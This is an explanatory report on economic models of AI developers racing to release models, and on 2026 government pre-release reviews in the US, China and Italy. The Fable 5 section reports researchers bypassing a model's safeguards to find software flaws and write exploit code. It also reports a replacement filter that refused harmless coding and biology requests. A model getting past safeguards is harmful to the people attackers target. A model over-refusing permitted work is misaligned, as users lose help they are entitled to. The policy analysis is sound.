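Developers in a race tend to release AI models too early, because each gains from being first and bears only part of the harm it risks. A required safety level can remove the reward for rushing if regulators can measure safety. Waiting periods do much less, and a rule that makes every developer spend more on safety does not stop the race. These conclusions come almost entirely from economic models, most of them published in 2026, and nobody has yet tested them on AI companies.

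### Why rivals rush

*AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), studies two firms that can each release an AI product now, or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases early withdraws its product if it turns out to be unsafe, but only after it has caused damage. If one firm releases early and the other releases later, the first keeps more than half the market.

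Suppose the two products use the same technology, so either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe. The market for safe products is worth $100 million in each of two periods, and unsafe ones cost their sellers $100 million in damages. Testing takes the first period and catches every danger. The table gives one firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

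| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Early, rival waits | Late, rival was early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | Both release early |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | Both wait or both rush |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | Both wait |

Both firms always do better if both wait. But when the first mover keeps 80 percent, each firm earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, so each would want to break a promise to wait. At 70 percent, a firm would wait if it were sure its rival would too, and it rushes only because it fears the rival won't. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Credible promises to wait from both firms would prevent it.

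The table leaves out any harm to the public beyond the $100 million the firms pay. In this example, waiting would have prevented all of that harm because the test is perfect.

Similar technology makes a race more likely because it raises the chance that both products turn out safe, which is the only case where the first mover's larger share matters. In the example, that chance is 45 percent, but it would be about 20 percent if the two risks were independent. A firm would then prefer to wait if its rival did, even if moving first gave it an 80 percent share.

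### When everyone waits for someone else

The opposite can happen when tests are poor, because a firm then learns more from a rival's release than from testing. Suppose tests catch only 70 percent of dangers, the chance of danger is 60 percent, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects $10 million. If only one does, it expects $4 million, while its rival expects $16 million because it can enter only if the product proves safe. If both wait, each expects $4.7 million. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so both wait, although both would earn more by releasing early.

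Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only in terms of the firms' profits. In the example, early release has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and waiting for the tests lowers that to about 31 percent. If the harm to society is large enough, and later profits don't count for much more than early ones, society also does best when nobody releases early. In that case, a regulator would have no reason to hurry developers who were holding back.

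Liability is part of the remedy. In this model, the best liability is the harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' gains to the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm, it should pay half the harm, because a firm that paid for all the harm but received only half the benefit would be too cautious. Liability set this way makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm still wants to beat the other. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules such as the EU AI Act. They also assume that withdrawing a product stops the harm, which isn't true of open-weight models.

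### A required safety level or a required wait?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary preprint, compares rules that could stop two firms from rushing. Each firm's model improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Its quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), so it approaches 1. The first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market, and both discount future profits at 10 percent a year. A firm that releases first at time t earns

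0.7 · e^(−0.1t) · (1 − e^(−t)).

The other firm then has no rival to beat to market, so it releases when doing so is most profitable, after about 29 months, and earns 0.215. Going first becomes as profitable as following at 4.6 months (t = 0.38), so neither firm risks waiting longer. The best release date for society is 31.7 months, when quality is 0.93, compared with 0.32 at 4.6 months.

A regulator can achieve this result by requiring a quality of 0.93, because then no firm can gain by finishing sooner. A charge equal to the harm delays the first release only to about 9 months, because it leaves the prize for being first.

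Qi claims that a mandatory wait before release lowers a model's quality. Under this rule, a firm announces that its model is finished, stops developing it and releases it after a fixed period. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier to keep the same release date, leaving less time for development. The preprint's own equations don't support this. A wait of Δ years multiplies the profits from leading and following by the same factor, e^(−0.1Δ). The factor cancels out when the two profits are compared, so firms should stop development when they would have stopped without the wait. Qi cancels the factor correctly in the proof but then makes the announcement earlier by the length of the wait.

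The table shows the difference for a wait of 2.3 months.

| Rule | Development stops | First release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 0.32 |
| Required quality of 0.93 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| Wait with a frozen model, as Qi reports it | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| Wait with a frozen model, corrected | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.32 |
| Wait during which the firm can improve the model | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.32 |

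In the last case, firms would announce earlier, since they lose nothing by announcing an unfinished model. A regulator could refuse unfinished models, but that would mean enforcing a minimum quality standard.

A wait could still lower quality for a reason outside Qi's model. If a competitor's next product will make an AI system obsolete on a known date, the wait shortens the time the system can be sold, which gives its developer a reason to submit it sooner. A wait also gives testers time to find dangerous systems, and Qi accepts that this benefit could outweigh the drawbacks of waiting. The value of a waiting period therefore seems to depend mainly on what people learn during it.

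The case for a required safety level also has weaknesses. Qi uses a single score for quality and safety, assuming that better models are safer. But a more capable AI model can also do more damage, so a minimum for general quality might allow the most dangerous models. The minimum has to apply to safety itself, and the regulator has to measure safety and know how much is enough. Qi points out that Europe has repeatedly been late in writing its technical standards, and that a standard nobody can define may have the same effect as a delay.

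### When pacing beats racing

Developers release one model after another, so a rule's effect on continuing development may matter more than its effect on one launch. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to raise their AI's capability, at any speed from zero to one. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

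A firm can race, developing at its top speed of 1, or pace, slowing to the speed g that keeps it level with the threshold. Its profit rises by α for each unit of capability it gains and falls by β for each unit its rival gains. Each firm's profit therefore grows at a rate of α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace.

Profit that starts at 1, grows at a constant rate and is discounted at a higher rate r is worth 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. If the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, each values the two paths at

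pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + h].

Here h is the effective hazard. The danger changes as the firms move away from the threshold, and h is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + h,

which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, so the hazard must be large enough to cancel it. If safety advances at half the top speed (g = 0.5) and profits grow by 2 percent a year when both firms race (α − β = 0.02), the cutoff for the hazard is 1 percent a year.

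AI profits could grow much faster than that. If they grew 20 percent a year, the cutoff hazard would be 10 percent a year, so firms in a booming market might prefer racing even when it is very dangerous. Firms also count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Society would lose more, so it would want them to pace at much lower hazards. Faster safety research helps because it lowers the cutoff. If g were 0.8 in the original example, the cutoff would be 0.4 percent.

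### Why firms may race anyway

Two firms can end up racing even when both would prefer pacing. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own capability but suffers less from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gets no such relief, so racing remains an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. This second cutoff is 3 percent if α is 0.06, β is 0.04 and r is 5 percent.

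| Effective hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 28.6 | Racing |
| 2% | 25 | 20 | Pacing or racing |
| 4% | 25 | 14.3 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The values are in years of current profit. At a hazard of 2 percent, each firm would lose a fifth of its value by racing, but neither can escape the race by slowing down on its own. A law that both firms expected the government to enforce could move them to pacing, and neither would then want to start a race. At a hazard of 0.5 percent, the firms would resist the law because racing is worth more to them than pacing.

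*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in a race. Players in its laboratory game responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave similarly, rivals could copy a company's restraint as well as its recklessness. But unlike companies, the players didn't answer to investors or face the consequences of a real disaster.

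Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. If that hazard is 2 percent, pacing in the example survives even if firms can hide a new model for almost 16 years. If it is 1.1 percent, just above the cutoff, pacing survives only if firms can hide a model for at most about 15 months. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models therefore help most when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an organization that could fill this role.

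The effect of a safety requirement also depends on when it is introduced. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, while the danger continues. At a hazard of 2 percent, they would wait for up to nine years, but at 1.1 percent for only about 14 months. If the gap were larger, both would rather race. If a government waits too long to act, developers who once wanted a common rule may therefore no longer want one.

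### How much slower would a common rule be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race among three laboratories. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan takes the race's length of 18 months and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule on speed, chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint value, would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

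The gap is so large because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A rule that binds all three laboratories removes the prize as a reason to hurry, because one of them will win it at any common speed. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

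If a government required every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, but didn't limit speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the laboratories would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, and by Gan's formula they would finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The same safety share combined with a common speed rule would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. The White House Accord sets no speed limit, so Gan expects the race to continue under it.

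These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan assumed the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the share of computing power that racing laboratories use for research, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose that share. The model therefore can't show whether real companies race. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain. The laboratories also get no value from serving customers, so they can use 75 percent of their computing power for capability and the other 25 percent for safety, which a company that needs revenue couldn't do. The model also leaves out what users lose by waiting, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best speed for society.

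The 25 percent rule sets an input, and a minimum standard for results could work differently. If developers had to show they could control a more capable model before training it, their speed would depend on their progress in safety, as it does under pacing. The standard would have to apply inside the laboratory, because much of the danger in Gan's model comes from training and running AI models before release.

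Reducing the number of competitors would also slow the race. In Gan's model, a race between two laboratories instead of three takes almost 28 months, and the risk is 53 percent. Qi also finds that more firms lead to earlier releases. Incumbents could use this argument to keep others out, but in Gan's model a common rule has a far larger effect without removing any competitor.

Publishing research has less certain effects. Gan finds that if every laboratory shared its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the same pace. In Qi's model, the leader hurries so that it can earn money before a trailing firm releases its AI model for free. Real releases look more like Qi's case, since companies choose what to publish and when.

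### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Even a developer with no rivals might move too fast while its technology's harms are uncertain. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about these harms over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when its productivity grows faster, because more is at stake if the harm turns out to be real. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough.

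The main reply to the case for delay is that people may learn about a technology's harms only by using it. According to Choi and colleagues, Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that the case depends on how society learns and whether it can reverse the harm.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion of irreversible damage and would otherwise bring $2 billion of benefits a year. Waiting a year to release it costs $1.8 billion in expected benefits. If research during that year would reveal the danger, waiting is clearly worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of $5 billion. If the danger can only be discovered through use, waiting wouldn't help, and it might be better to release the model to 1 percent of users first. If the damage is proportional to use, the expected harm from this trial is only $50 million, and the trial could reveal the danger before a full release. A small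 trial wouldn't limit the damage this way if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends that the regulator cap how far a developer can scale up a technology in each period, and revise the cap as evidence arrives. This gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer is learning privately. A developer that stays below the cap probably has bad news, and society would want it to slow down too. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) uses similar reasoning to support regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product within limits.

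Unlike a fixed waiting period, an adaptive cap can rise quickly when the evidence is good. But Koh and Sanguanmoo model only one developer. A developer with a rival might go up to the cap even when its private information is bad, which would remove some of the extra caution that makes the cap work so well.

### Rivals in countries without the rule

A minimum safety standard for AI products can apply to foreign products too, as it does to imported cars, so foreign developers gain no advantage in the regulated market. They could still sell less safe models elsewhere, and Qi warns that firms may release models earlier in countries without a standard. A limit on the speed of development, by contrast, applies only to laboratories the government can regulate, so those laboratories could lose their lead in every market.

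By Gan's figures, if one of the three laboratories alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would bring. A country that regulated two of the three would presumably reduce the risk more.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the earlier example, if the rival never slowed down, the leading country would gain from pacing only if the hazard exceeded 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent if the rival would pace too. But if the leader were six months ahead and slowed to half speed, the rival would need a year to catch up, and the leader could spend that year at the safety threshold.

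Choi and colleagues suggest that avoiding a global race may take cooperation between the two countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated over nuclear weapons. Each government would need a way to check the other's unreleased models, because the longer either side can hide its progress, the more it gains by cheating.

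## What has happened where AI models needed clearance before release?

So far, governments have held AI models back only briefly, and the delays don't show up in measures of AI progress. In June 2026, the United States forced one new model off the market for 19 days and limited another to about 20 partners for 13 days. China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023 and has approved hundreds of them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, which let economists compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

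### The American record

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | President Trump postpones an order setting up a voluntary 90-day review |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order with a voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
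| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to approved partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 7 July | OpenAI gets the go-ahead for GPT-5.6 and launches it publicly on 9 July |
| 3 August | The White House says its review framework is finished but doesn't publish it |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a phased release of GPT-6 Astra |
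| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |

The review grew out of concern about Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April. Trump postponed the first version of the order hours before he was due to sign it. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that he feared it could hurt American companies competing with China. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks helped stop that version and dropped his opposition once the review shrank to 30 days.

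Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that officials had also considered making reviews mandatory, but the final order rules out compulsory licensing. It gave agencies 60 days to decide which models to cover, and the first dispute arose after ten days.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

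The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

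If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. It also argued that if a government recalled models over such narrow flaws, it would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass.

The Brennan Center raises another possible motive. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February over limits on military use of its models, and some observers wondered whether the dispute had influenced the ban. Allies of the administration denied that it had, and outsiders can't tell who is right because there is no published standard.

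Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model now also refused basic biology questions.

Such false alarms can outnumber real threats. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks it but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. The filter then blocks about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous request could help someone shut down a hospital, but it makes the product worse for many people who pose no risk.

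The episode also provides a little evidence that Anthropic redirected effort. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. The order came later, so it can't have caused that move. Afterwards, Anthropic promised dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint work with the government. It gave no figure, so nobody can compare this with the resources it uses to make models more capable.

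### Why OpenAI waited

A source told Axios that officials stepped in over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. In OpenAI's own tests, the model fell below the company's "critical" level for cyberattack capability. It found bugs in the code behind Chrome and Firefox but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. The government may have had a stricter threshold or wanted time to examine the model.

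Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He didn't say what they were, so it is hard to judge how much the 13 days improved safety. He also said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next round to go more smoothly.

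### Is this licensing?

Officials and OpenAI have given conflicting accounts of the government's role in releases. The White House said in July that decisions about when and how to release models "rest entirely with the companies". But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI publicly described a milder process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

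*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes two critics who consider the arrangement a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school calls it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calls it "informal". Both object that the rules are improvised. Other critics add that a company refused access to the market has no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

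Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The think tank worries that a president could use this power to reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

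The threat probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. "Licensing" describes the case of GPT-5.6 better than that of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released without asking permission. The government used a recall power on Fable 5, and Anthropic then needed approval to bring it back.

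Many of the critics don't want the government to give up control. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would measure what a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to act, though they would need to check it because the developers wrote it themselves.

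The framework that the White House finished in August did little to address critics' concerns. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the criteria for which models it covers are classified and that open-weight models are exempt for now. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the outlet that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

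Secrecy stops developers from training for the test, but examiners can keep the questions secret and still publish the topics and the pass mark. The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because developers can't recall these models once they are released.

The Brennan Center also points out a gap in the order. If officials still have doubts after 30 days, the developer may release the model anyway, but it would risk an order like the one against Fable 5. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, expects large developers to cope with reviews more easily than small ones.

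### Holds that companies chose

OpenAI itself delayed the next big release, GPT-6 Astra, for more safety testing after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cyberattack, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model did reach that level, and OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations first. Later that month, the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

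These decisions make the effect of government reviews harder to measure. A developer might have held a model back even without a review, or because it expected trouble from officials. Only in the second case did the review cause the delay, even though no official ordered it.

### How much progress is a month?

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its capability index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by roughly 14 × d/365 points during a hold of d days.

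| Hold | Days | Points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | 13 | 0.5 |
| Fable 5's withdrawal | 19 | 0.7 |
| Longest review under the June order | 30 | 1.2 |
| Access period in the bill that opponents blocked | 45 | 1.7 |
| Review in the May draft | 90 | 3.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points in November, which is about 130 days of progress at the trend rate. Even a 90-day review would delay a release by less than that. The delay could still matter a great deal to a company whose rival faced no review, or to a hospital that needed the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers did.

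How much repeated holds slow progress depends on whether work on the next model has to wait. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 120 days and each one adds 4.6 points, or 14 points a year. If every model waits 30 days for clearance while work on the next one continues, publicly available models stay 1.2 points behind where they would have been. If work on the next model can't start until the last one is released, a new model arrives every 150 days and progress slows to 11.2 points a year. After two years, the gap is 5.6 points.

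Real development lies between these cases. Sales pay for computing power, users reveal faults that testers missed, and developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. The hold on GPT-5.6 probably did little harm in any of these ways. It was short, and OpenAI still got feedback from its partners. The government's request concerned outside customers, so the company could presumably keep using the model in its own research.

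The Fable 5 order went further by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models. If those employees used the models in their research, the order may have slowed work on future models as well as sales. The SAFE AI bill would carry a similar risk if it made developers wait for government tests before using a model internally. That wait may be worth accepting to reduce dangers inside the laboratory, but it would slow progress more than an equally long wait before public release.

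### Did progress slow after June?

The index shows no sign that requiring clearance slowed progress. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 169. Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that week. The score rose 5 points in 67 days, compared with about 2.6 points had the earlier trend continued. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 later in November.

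The reviews may still have slowed progress. Records come in jumps, so anyone measuring progress on 8 November would have seen none for two months. Developers had probably done much of the work on the autumn models before June, and their spending on computing power was growing, so progress might have been faster without the reviews. There is also no good comparison group, because the government intervened with both leading American developers. The expected effect of the two holds, less than a point each, is too small to detect among jumps of 5 points.

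### China's compulsory filing

China has a much longer record of clearing AI services before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules exempt research and internal use, so a developer can keep improving a model while waiting for clearance.

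The company first applies to its provincial office, with a safety report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator. A company that only builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can register locally through a simpler procedure. This puts most of the burden on the developer of the underlying model, where the work of Laufer and colleagues suggests it should fall.

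Guidance issued in February 2024 set numerical pass marks, which the American review does not have, at least publicly. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The last limit is a sensible protection against filters that block too much.

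But these pass marks mainly suit harms that each do limited damage. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be far too lenient if each one helped somebody build a weapon. The guidance covers discrimination, privacy and other risks, but it also covers political content, including anything that violates "core socialist values", so some of the work companies do to comply is research into censorship rather than safety.

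The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 600 in 2025, so the system hasn't closed the market. But the published lists leave out companies that failed, gave up or never applied. Economists don't seem to have measured how many such companies there were or how long approval usually takes.

Baidu, an early applicant, waited 168 days to open its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public. It unveiled the chatbot on 16 March 2023 and opened it on 31 August, as one of the first approved services. The Interim Measures weren't in force for the first 152 of those days, so uncertainty about the coming rules may have caused more of the delay than the review itself. Baidu let invited users try the chatbot during the wait.

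Chinese developers have since become serious competitors, and Axios mentions their increasingly capable open models as one of the pressures on American companies. This is evidence that compulsory filing doesn't prevent innovation, but it doesn't show whether China would have advanced faster without the filing requirement, especially since American export controls restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips over the same period.

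### Four weeks without ChatGPT

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the Fable 5 order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Italy had done something similar within its own borders three years earlier. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on personal information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

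Because the rest of Europe kept ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could use difference-in-differences, comparing how output changed among programmers in Italy and in other European countries. They measured output on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The first version of their paper, published within weeks, covered more than 8,000 users and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools for getting round internet blocks more often, which may explain the quick recovery.

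Halving output for two days loses one day's work, or about 5 percent of a month's output. But a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. One possible reason the less experienced programmers improved is that they had been accepting mistakes from ChatGPT that they couldn't recognise.

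The study measures how a ban affects people who use AI, so it is weak evidence about whether developers would invent less. It is also a poor guide to how much harm a ban would do today, because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Losing every such tool for a month would probably do far more damage than losing ChatGPT did in 2023. But when Fable 5 became unavailable, its users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model the same day.
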